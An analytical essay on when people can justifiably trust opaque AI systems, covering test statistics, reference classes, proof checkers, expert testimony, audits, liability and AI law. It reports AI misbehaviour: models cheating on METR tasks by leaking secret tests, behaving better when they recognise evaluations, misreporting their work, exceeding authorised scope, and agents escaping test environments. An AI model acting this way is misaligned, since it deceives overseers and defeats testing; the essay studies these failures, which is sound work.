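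When the stakes are modest, a short test can be enough. The importer should accept an unchecked offer only if the program is right more than 90% of the time, and 29 correct translations in a row support that with 95% confidence. If an error would cost her 999 times what she stands to gain, the program must be right more than 99.9% of the time, and she needs about 3,000 correct translations in a row to support that with the same confidence.

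Durán and Pozzi wonder whether doctors are still entitled to rely on a generally reliable program after it tells a patient with cancer that he is healthy. The same mathematics helps here. One failure in *n* tests raises the upper bound from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or from 0.30% to 0.47% after 1,000 tests. That alone is hardly a reason to stop using the program, but the cause of the mistake may matter more than the count. One failure is reason enough to stop if the program missed the tumour because the image came from a new kind of scanner and the hospital is about to buy ten of them.

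Testing becomes much less practical when failures have to be very rare. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher than that of ordinary traffic. Traffic in the United States was then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without causing a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

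A self-driving car exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing this test by covering 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe would have about a 74% chance. Kalra and Paddock found that a company would need about 8.8 billion miles of driving to estimate its cars' death rate to within 20%. A larger fleet would cover that distance sooner, and a company can also count minor crashes, which are far more common. But a car that is good at avoiding minor crashes may not be equally good at avoiding fatal ones.

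Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini had reached a bleaker result for aircraft software in 1993. Aviation rules require that some systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion failure-free hours of testing to support such a claim, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini also considered an engineer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After *t* hours without a failure, she should give the system a probability of *t*/(*t* + *s*) of surviving another *s* hours. After one failure-free year, this gives a 50% chance of surviving another year and about a 9% chance of surviving another ten.

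The engineer could be more confident if she had other evidence, such as a mathematical proof about the code or the record of similar systems. But a test of practical length could leave her nearly certain only if she was nearly certain already, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence was strong enough to justify that much confidence beforehand.

### Whether the tests resemble use

All these figures assume that the tests are independent and are a fair sample of the cases the system will be given. Suppose the translator checked 1,000 letters, but they were all copies of 20 standard letters with different names and dates. That is closer to 20 tests than to 1,000, so the upper bound on the failure rate is nearer 14% than 0.3%.

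Gaps in the sample can matter even more. If a share *w* of real cases is of a kind the tests left out, the system might fail on all of them, so the upper bound on its failure rate is about *w* + (1 − *w*) × 3/*n*. With *w* = 2% and 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 2.3%. A million more clean tests of the same kinds would only reduce it to 2%.

Buijsman describes such a gap in Tesla's self-driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed the car on the highway. He says people usually discover mistakes like this only through extensive testing, because nobody understands the systems well enough to foresee them. The moon looks full for only a few nights a month, and engineers who tested the car only by day or on cloudy nights could have driven any distance without seeing the problem.

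Tests can also leave out the user. Developers usually measure a program's accuracy on its own, but doctors and recruiters use it to help them decide. In a 2023 study by Schemmer and colleagues, which Buijsman describes, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. An AI system was 86% accurate at this. People working alone were right 55.5% of the time, and people who could see the system's advice were right 53.9% of the time. This was largely because people with the advice kept their first answer in 72% of the cases where the advice differed from it. Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem in 2022 among 181 professional recruiters. Those with an 85% accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

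Buijsman sees this as a reason to want explanations even if one cares only about outcomes, because without them people struggle to know when to follow a system. But in experiments by Bansal's group, explanations led people to accept more advice whether or not it was right. The findings more clearly support testing the doctor and the program together. A hospital that has tested only the program has no record of how the two perform together, which is how it plans to use them.

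### Whether the system stays the same

Old evidence about aspirin still applies because a tablet contains the same molecule today as in 1899. Software can change overnight and keep its name, so evidence about an earlier version may not apply to the current one. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a new test of whether a model that faces a hard or impossible task will go beyond what the user authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in the released product, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not stay within its authorised scope.

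Anyone who had treated the 0% as part of the record of "Astra" would have been badly misled about the next version. OpenAI may have used different tests for the two models, so the figures do not measure how much changed, but they do suggest that a new version needs its own record. If we know that an update changed only the colour of the buttons, we can reasonably keep most of the old evidence, but with a retrained network it is hard to know what else has changed.

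Even for GPT-6 Astra itself, the failure rates ruled out by the 0% result depend on the number of runs. Twenty runs without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 14%, and a thousand with a rate as high as 0.3%.

### Which cases count

Suppose a sepsis program made no mistakes on 1,000 test patients, 12 of whom were on dialysis. A doctor wants to use it for a patient on dialysis. The full record gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, while the 12 dialysis cases alone give a bound of 22%. If the patient is also over seventy and has just had surgery, the record may contain no similar case.

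Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which the logician John Venn described in the nineteenth century. Every case belongs to many classes, and each class may have a different rate of failure. A narrower class is more relevant but contains fewer cases. The doctor should use the class defined by whatever affects the program's mistakes, but she may not be able to tell from the record what that is. If dialysis changes the blood readings the program uses, she should rely on the 12 cases; otherwise, she can use all 1,000.

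For decades, people judged aspirin's safety by the wrong class of patients. Around 1980, when aspirin had been on sale for eighty years, American studies linked its use in children recovering from flu or chickenpox to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal disease that damages the brain and liver. Aspirin's excellent record in adults was no evidence about its safety in these children, and nobody had known that a separate record was needed for them. The case is consistent with Baron's view that past evidence can justify reliance on an unexplained system, but it shows that the evidence has to come from cases relevantly similar to those in which the system will be used.

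An AI system can do well in one kind of test and badly in another that sounds much the same. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the real target depends on, although Astra's 0% in OpenAI's test might suggest that it exceeds its authority less often than Sol. The attacks were simulated, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes, and harmed no real system. Both results may be correct, and a company that wants to know whether Astra will exceed its authority in an accounting department cannot tell from them alone which test is the better guide.

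### Whether the system behaves differently when tested

In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would not have exposed this, because the cars would have passed them. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

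Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, published a joint study of covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule. They reported that over part of an experimental training run, the share of cases in which a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. They also trained models to act covertly less often, and the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. Some of this improvement may have come from the model recognising the tests. Covert actions became less common when the researchers made a model's reasoning treat the situation more as a test, and more common when they made it do so less.

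Findings from 2026 suggest that newer models do this too. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about its test environment. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and adds that the earlier model was already highly aware, sometimes without mentioning it. These findings come from different models and tests, so they do not show how fast awareness is growing.

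Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognised 950 of 1,000 tests, only the other 50 are evidence about how it behaves in ordinary use, and the upper bound on its failure rate is about 6% instead of 0.3%. If the model's output never shows that it recognised a test, the tester cannot know that only 50 of her tests are useful.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tasks, and OpenAI told it of incidents in which the model had concealed misbehaviour. METR finds the discovery of this behaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models seemed to misbehave much less, METR might become more concerned, since they could have learned to avoid detection. This is reasonable as long as evaluators can use evidence other than good behaviour to distinguish a model that misbehaves less from one that hides it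 better. Otherwise a model could never earn trust, because good and bad results would both count against it. METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to make this distinction, and that ordinary tests before release are not enough.

Testers can also make their tests harder to recognise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on simulated coding work from inside the company. Simulated everyday work probably gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented story about a company hiding a serious secret. It also resembles real use more closely, at least for customers who use the model for coding.

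### What counts as success

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol also shows that a track record depends on how people score it. METR wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a human would take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time, not how long the model can run.

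Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task had ruled out. On one task it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the secret tests that METR would use to mark its work. On another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate then depended almost entirely on what METR did with the cheating:

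| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Someone who wants a program written should count cheating as failure, because code that only fools the tests is useless to them. The cheating is of more interest to someone worried about misuse of the model, since breaking into a marking system takes skill. But the tasks were meant to measure a different skill, so the 270-hour figure doesn't measure this one. Leaving the cheating out isn't neutral either, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

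METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other test scores OpenAI had shared that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. A computational reliabilist would approve of turning to other indicators when one fails. However, some of these indicators came from OpenAI, which was selling the model, so they were not fully independent.

The 11.3-hour estimate may still be too high, because METR could only mark down the cheating it detected. The cheating rate may also differ in other settings, since METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect it.

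### What knowledge of the mechanism adds

By late January 1986, NASA's space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the rule of three, that record still left room for a failure rate of about 12%. The more serious problem was that the rubber seals in the booster rockets had never flown colder than about 12°C, and on the morning of the next launch they were close to freezing. Engineers at the company that made the boosters knew that cold rubber stiffens and fills a gap more slowly, and they advised against launching. Managers overruled them. Hot gas escaped past a seal, and *Challenger* broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

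The 24 flights did not show whether a cold launch was safe, because none had taken place in such cold weather. The engineers could see the danger because they knew something about why the seals worked, without needing to understand the whole shuttle. Their evidence was not conclusive, since gas had also leaked past a seal on a much warmer day. But they understood enough to tell which difference between this flight and the others was likely to matter. The doctor with the dialysis patient likewise needs to know which differences are likely to matter.

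So understanding the mechanism is most useful where conditions are new. In familiar conditions, a long record may make it unnecessary, as it did for adults taking aspirin for headaches. Understanding a mechanism can also make people overconfident. After Vane's discovery, researchers worked out that aspirin harms the stomach because some of the prostaglandins it blocks protect the stomach's lining. Drug companies then designed painkillers that mostly spared the protective ones. Merck's Vioxx, which went on sale in 1999, did cause fewer ulcers. The theory about the stomach was right, but it didn't cover the drug's other effects. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a trial found that it roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes.

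The best use of a partial explanation may therefore be to improve the tests. If engineers learn that a car's software identifies traffic lights by colour and roundness, they can test whether it mistakes the moon for one. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognising an evaluation, suppressed them, and ran the tests again. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often. The researchers could not be sure that they had found every such pattern, or that suppressing the patterns had no other effects. Still, the result suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, which they could not have learned by repeating the same tests.

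London could accept all this. He objected to giving up accuracy for explanations where people do not understand the causes, and partial knowledge of a mechanism need not reduce accuracy. Such knowledge would also help users predict where a system will fail, so they know which outputs to check.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company had designed the model to do more complex work with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to exceed what testers had authorised without checking with them first. Mint also reports that it used outside tools when this was unsafe.

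Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less "lazy", or less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. She described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds, and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work to users. It might well have ranked above the model already on sale in a test that measured only how many tasks each finished.

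OpenAI did not need to explain the behaviour before acting on the results. The usual worry about testing is that a model may recognise the tests and behave better than it otherwise would, which is no reason to dismiss a bad result. The tests may have been unusually provocative, in which case the model would misbehave less often in ordinary use. But customers would have given it long tasks, watched it less, and relied on its own reports to learn what it had done.

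OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company said the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, so its good results are weaker evidence that it is safe to leave unattended than GPT-6.1's bad results were that GPT-6.1 was not.

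## Checked results, experts and institutions as grounds for trust

A model that recognises a test may behave differently once the test is over. This matters much less when users can check the output, because a correct answer is correct whatever the model does on other occasions. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a talk about 2⁶⁷ − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. Mathematicians already knew that this number was not prime, but nobody had found its factors. Cole found them in a search that he later said had taken him "three years of Sundays". According to a well-known story, he multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on the blackboard without saying a word, arrived at 2⁶⁷ − 1, and sat down to applause.

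The audience could confirm Cole's factors with one multiplication, without knowing how he had found them or whether he had been right before. Finding the smaller factor by trying each prime number in turn would have taken more than ten million divisions.

Checking a result is sometimes not much easier than finding it. To check a translation, the importer's translator has to read the Japanese text and work out what it means, which is most of the work of translating it. The difficulty also depends on what the program claims. If it reports that some software crashes when a user types a 300-letter name, an engineer can check by typing one, but no single trial can confirm a claim that nothing will make the software crash.

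When a full check takes too much computation, a random one may be enough. Suppose a program multiplies two matrices (square tables of numbers), A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns, and gives the answer C. Repeating the calculation by the school method takes a billion multiplications. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed choosing a random column *r* of zeros and ones and comparing A(B*r*) with C*r*, which takes only about three million. The two always match if C is right, and they differ at least half the time if C contains any error. After 20 random columns, the chance of missing an error is at most 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million.

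This resembles reliability testing, but here the randomness comes from choices the user makes after the program has answered, so the program can't detect the test and perform better on it. The result also applies to this particular answer, so she doesn't need to know whether earlier cases were similar.

### A proof that nobody can read

Under the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and checking them with a computer. The checking took about 1,200 hours of computer time, and no mathematician could read through it.

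The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that anyone who accepts the four-color theorem has to change the concept of proof, which until then had meant something a mathematician could survey from beginning to end. He imagined Martian mathematicians whose greatest member, Simon, proves so many results that the others start to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer is much the same kind of step, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable. That evidence comes from experience, so on his view the theorem rests partly on something like an experiment.

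Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people check it, not part of what makes it a proof. He seems to be right, but readers in 1976 still needed some reason to think the programs contained no mistakes.

In 2005, Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research gave mathematicians a better reason to trust the proof of the four color theorem. With help from Benjamin Werner, he wrote out the whole proof, including the part done by computer, in the language of Coq. Coq is a proof assistant, a program that checks whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and the steps before it. People still cannot survey the proof, but they now have to trust Coq instead of Appel and Haken's programs or Gonthier himself, because Coq would have rejected an invalid step whoever wrote it. Mathematicians have also used Coq to check many other proofs.

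### What a proof checker leaves to trust

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, another proof assistant. Outsiders can check those proofs by running Lean, even though they cannot examine the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Human referees still need to check those results, which would take one referee nearly eight years if there were 200 of them and each took two weeks.

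Even when Lean accepts a proof, someone has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript says in English. In Lean's arithmetic of natural numbers, 3 − 5 and 3 divided by 0 both equal 0. People who know these conventions find them harmless, but other readers may misread a theorem. A statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. For example, every whole number that is both even and odd is a perfect square, because there are no such numbers. A model rewarded only for proofs that Lean accepts may learn to produce such statements. Reading the statement is usually far quicker than reading the proof, though in advanced mathematics the definitions behind the statement can be long.

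Readers also have to trust the checker's core, the part of the program that decides whether a step is valid. Its designers keep it small so that people can examine it, but it can still be wrong. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in the proof checker Coq. A mathematician is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, but a system that tries millions of proofs until one passes is more likely to. It therefore makes sense to run important proofs through a second checker written by other people.

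Finally, the theorem may not cover what the user cares about. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues used random programs to test compilers, which turn a programmer's code into instructions for a machine. They found errors in every compiler they tried. One compiler, CompCert, had a machine-checked proof, and all its errors were in parts that the proof did not cover. They found none in the proved part after about six years of processor time. So a proof can make software much more reliable, but only in what the proof covers. A bank could prove that its loan program follows the bank's written rules even if those rules are unfair.

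Most questions people ask AI systems cannot be turned into an exact statement to prove. Nobody can state in Lean, for example, that a patient has sepsis or would be better off without an operation.

### Choosing between experts

Someone who cannot check an answer may depend on an expert's word for it, as Hardwig argued, but she has to find the right expert. Alvin Goldman, whose reliabilism Durán and Formanek adapted, took up this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Suppose two surgeons disagree about whether Maria needs a heart operation. Goldman describes five kinds of evidence that a layperson like her could use:

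- the arguments each surgeon gives, including the replies to the other's;
- whether other experts agree;
- appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including degrees and licences;
- the surgeons' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Maria can't judge the medical premises of anyone's argument, but Goldman suggests that she may notice if one surgeon answers every objection while the other has no reply. This is weak evidence, since a quick talker may be a poor doctor. She also asks an AI chatbot, and its replies to objections are even weaker evidence, because it can answer almost any objection fluently and argue for either side. She would do better to ask it for claims she can look up.

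Agreement among experts adds evidence only to the extent that they think for themselves. Goldman warns that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion. Suppose Maria's question has two answers that are equally likely beforehand, and each of two AI systems is right 80% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently and give the same answer, it is right with probability 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. The figure is still 80% if the second system always copies the first, and about 86% if it copies half the time. Systems that learned from much the same text probably fall in between, and asking the same system twice is close to copying.

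A surgeon's licence is good evidence of competence because human skills tend to go together. Someone who can answer difficult questions about heart drugs will usually also notice that she has the wrong patient's chart. An AI system may have the skills an exam tests without the others, so a high mark in a medical exam is weaker evidence of how it would perform on a ward than the same mark would be for a doctor. An appraisal by doctors who have tried the system on a ward is better evidence than the exam mark.

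Conflicts of interest arise mainly for the people behind the system. The company that sells a program may earn a fee when the program recommends surgery, but the program itself does not. Training can still bias the program, for instance if users gave higher ratings to answers they liked, so Maria should not tell it which answer she hopes for.

Track records carry over best. A layperson can judge them because, as Goldman points out, a prediction can be hard to make but easy to verify later. Someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day. Maria can likewise find out how many patients survived, though the limits of testing still apply.

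She might also be impressed that millions of people trust the system. Di Nucci (2025), in *Trusting Experts?*, argues that an expert has to be trustworthy but need not have anyone's trust. Someone with real knowledge but no qualifications may deserve clients but have none. By the same reasoning, a system that millions of people trust need not be an expert.

Di Nucci's hardest case is a future version of ChatGPT that is reliable but opaque. He says people ought to trust it if its advice is consistently good, even if they don't understand it. But if nobody knows why it gives the advice it does, opponents can easily contest the advice in a political debate, which makes the system of little use as an expert. He admits that some real systems may fall between these cases. The same system could also be expert enough for Maria, who needs good advice, but not for a health minister, who needs advice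 she can defend in parliament.

He ends with a possible paradox, that a scientist who cares about public trust might be less trustworthy because they care about something other than evidence. As he says, this follows only if true experts care about evidence alone. That condition seems too strict, since a surgeon may want Maria's trust because the evidence favours operating. The paradox is more useful as a warning about AI companies, which can make a system more convincing without improving its advice.

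### Trusting the makers of an opaque tool

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that current theories cannot explain how scientists could properly depend on opaque AI tools. She accepts what she calls the necessary trust view, that researchers like Hardwig's physicists have to trust one another and not merely rely on one another. This includes trusting colleagues to make acceptable choices between risks, such as how many false alarms to tolerate in order to miss fewer tumours. Peer review and careful records keep this trust within limits. Trust extends to instruments through the people who understand them, as when a biologist who doesn't understand her microscope trusts the engineers who do.

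Koskinen thinks this chain breaks with a neural network. Even its developers don't know everything relevant about how it reaches its results, so nobody can take informed responsibility for the choices built into it, and the network can't take responsibility either. Scientists are left to rely on it blindly. One of her examples is a small printed patch of psychedelic colours that Tom Brown and colleagues designed. Image classifiers label any picture containing the patch as a toaster, whatever else is in it. She agrees that computational reliabilism describes well how scientists use such tools, but she objects that it explains only reliance and leaves out the responsible people whom scientists need to trust.

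Peters also accepts the necessary trust view but, like Baron, compares neural networks with human minds. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to plaques on the scan and describe her training and past accuracy, but she can't guarantee that nothing irrelevant influenced her diagnosis. If trust required that guarantee, scientists couldn't trust one another.

Peters proposes that scientists can trust developers whose models meet five conditions. The models must be accurate, validated by AI experts, designed with scientists in the field, and monitored so that they stay reliable. Their explanations must also be understandable and faithful enough for the purpose. He adds that trust comes in degrees, so the remaining uncertainty may reduce trust without destroying it.

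In a response published in May 2024, Koskinen insisted that someone must be able to explain, on request, the criteria behind individual classifications. Peters had also objected that her view would let developers escape responsibility by claiming ignorance. She answered that developers can be morally and legally responsible for making a tool whose results they cannot vouch for. This seems right, since a company that sells a harmful medicine is hardly less to blame because it does not understand the medicine. Peters thinks her answer still excuses developers too easily, because they choose the training data and the tests and so can vouch for a good deal.

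Peters's comparison with human minds is a strong reason to think that Koskinen asks for too much, but it doesn't show that a neural network is as good as a radiologist in this respect. Radiologists make mistakes that other radiologists know to look for, whereas a neural network can make mistakes that no radiologist would, such as taking a brain for a toaster because of a sticker. Peters's last condition also requires some explanation, so he rejects only the demand for full transparency.

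The three-place account of trust suggests a compromise. A scientist can trust developers to have run the tests they describe, reported the failures, and set the false alarm rate at the level they stated, because they know whether they did these things. But she can't trust them to vouch for the criteria behind every classification, because they don't know those criteria, so there she has to rely on the test results. This is less than Koskinen asks for, but the scientist's reliance isn't blind, and if someone invented the test results, she can hold that person responsible.

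### Users' judgment

People who work with a system every day may also learn when to rely on it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) develops Wood's comparison of AI users to dog handlers. It argues that experienced people can see what matters in a situation without following a rule, and can apply this skill to the system itself. For example, a targeting program may correctly identify an enemy soldier, but a good officer notices that the man is bathing and hesitates.

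Their default is not to use an opaque system, but they make exceptions because they think of judgment as a resource that runs out. A commander may be able to handle the present threats herself but expect to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. If neither her staff nor any simpler system can help, she may leave some tasks to an opaque system, such as intercepting missiles, and save her judgment for the rest. If she understands the system only slightly, she should set tight limits on where and when it operates. A commander who can't admit her limits should not have such a system.

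The difficulty is that an exhausted commander has to judge how exhausted she is. It would be safer for her to decide while she is rested which tasks she will hand over and when. Wood and Rebera do allow for institutional rules that make people reconsider snap decisions.

Long use of a system may also weaken its users' judgment. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports research in which systems that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time. When such a system later went wrong, those people were less able to notice even obvious errors. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, published in War on the Rocks, argues that Western militaries cannot keep their current standard of human oversight if AI selects targets at machine speed, and should agree now on which judgments humans will keep making. Users'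 judgment therefore seems better suited to deciding where to use a system than to catching its mistakes while it runs.

### Liability, audits and incident reports

Many people who depend on an AI system never use it and know no experts. They may still have a reason to trust it if the law makes carelessness expensive. Suppose a company can save £2 million by skipping some safety tests, but skipping them will lead to £50 million of damage. If there is only a 2% chance that the victims can trace the damage to the company and make it pay, skipping the tests costs it £1 million on average, so the company gains. If the chance is 10%, the average cost is £5 million, and the company does better to test. In general, liability encourages testing when the damage multiplied by the chance of having to pay for it is greater than the saving.

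A patient who knows that *q* is high has evidence about the company's motives, even if she knows nothing about its software. This resembles Hardin's encapsulated interest, except that the company's interest in her safety comes from the law rather than from a relationship with her.

No company can pay more than it has, however, so a firm worth £100 million has little more to fear from causing £10 billion of damage than from causing £100 million. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds that essential gaps remain in the law on AI agents, especially for the developers of AI models. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Ryan Calo, co-director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case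 over an attack by AI agents would succeed, because prosecutors would have to prove that the company was at least reckless. Now that some such attacks have happened, he expects it to be easier to prove that a later one was foreseeable.

Liability gives a company a motive to be careful but does not make it competent. An independent audit can provide evidence of competence if the auditor is willing and able to fail a bad product. Suppose 80% of products are safe and an auditor passes 99% of the safe ones. If the auditor also passes 90% of the unsafe ones, approval raises the probability that a product is safe only from 80% to about 81%. If the auditor passes 20% of the unsafe ones, approval raises it to about 95%. How many unsafe products an auditor catches depends partly on what the auditor can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024)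 argues that auditors need to do more than put questions to a system and read the answers. Transparency to the auditor may be enough for the people who rely on the audit.

Incident reports combine the experience of many users. A fault that harms one patient in 10,000 may look like bad luck in every hospital where it occurs, and become obvious only when someone puts the reports together. Companies can become less willing to report incidents if they are punished for what they report. American aviation deals with this problem partly through a confidential reporting system, run by NASA since 1976. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Reports are of limited use if nobody follows them up. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) notes that American state laws require AI developers to report safety incidents but do not say what investigation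 must follow or what evidence the company must keep.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, but some of its main duties do not yet apply. Makers of high-risk systems will have to give the organisations that use them enough information to interpret the output. People seriously affected by a decision based on such a system will be entitled to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The rejected loan applicant should benefit, because the Act generally treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. The explanation would not cover the network's inner workings, but he probably wouldn't need it to. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates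 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Because the right to an explanation depends on the high-risk category, it will probably do little for the applicant before December 2027.

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires annual audits of frontier AI developers from 2028. It is also binding, but Congress could override it. The podcast host Rob Wiblin reports that Anthropic has been promoting a draft federal bill that would bar states from requiring independent evaluations or incident reports. He says the bill would void most of the main AI laws of California, Illinois and New York. Someone who trusts a developer today because it will be audited from 2028 is therefore also relying on Congress not to override the law.

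Other commitments have no legal force. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see much that an ordinary auditor cannot, but the companies could withdraw these voluntary promises after an unwelcome finding. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on her experience as a member of Meta's Oversight Board to consider what effective oversight of AI would require. Her title alludes to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. A voluntary pledge includes no such protection against a change of mind.

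A person who trusts a system because a regulator approved it has to ask whether the regulator is competent and independent. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The American aviation regulator had certified the aircraft, but it had left much of the work to Boeing's own employees, so passengers who trusted the certificate were relying more than they knew on Boeing's checks of its own aircraft.

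Replacing a question about a network with a question about a regulator can still be worthwhile, because more people can answer it. A journalist who knows nothing about neural networks can find out who pays an auditor and whether that auditor has ever given anyone a failing result. But even good institutions often act too late. Vagle, in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, describes the arrest of Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025, after AI had linked her to a bank fraud in North Dakota. A judge dismissed the charges on 24 December, after she had spent more than five months in jail.

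### Whether accountability needs scrutiny

Liability and audits depend on someone being able to find out what a system did. Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that progress in what AI can do must not make it harder to scrutinise. They begin with the incidents of 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies. Their claim can be set out as an argument:

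1. To hold a company accountable for what its system did, others need evidence of what happened and why.
2. The harder a system is to scrutinise, the less of this evidence they can get.
3. So systems that are harder to scrutinise weaken accountability.

The premise about evidence is too strong for some kinds of liability. A man whose tiger injures a neighbour generally has to pay however careful he was, and the court does not need to know why the tiger attacked. Gervais and Nay (2026) add in *The Phantom Agent* that even where liability depends on intent, a legal finding of intent has never been just a description of someone's mental state. Courts routinely infer intent from conduct, or attribute it to a company for practical reasons, and could treat AI systems in a similar way.

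The law can also make opacity a problem for the company instead of the victim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the Directive, a court can presume that a product was defective if the victim shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A company that expects to lose such cases has a reason to build systems it can explain in court.

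But the victim still has to know whom to sue. If an agent deletes the records of a break-in, the company it attacked may never learn whose agent it was. The *q* in the liability formula then falls, so careless companies have less to fear. O'Keefe and Winter's argument is strongest here, although a secure log of the agent's actions might be enough to identify its owner. Investigators need more than a log to tell an accident from a plan, or to prevent another attack. Greenblatt said the agents' written reasoning made this work much easier in the Hugging Face investigation. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful ways of monitoring AI systems could become less effective as AI develops.

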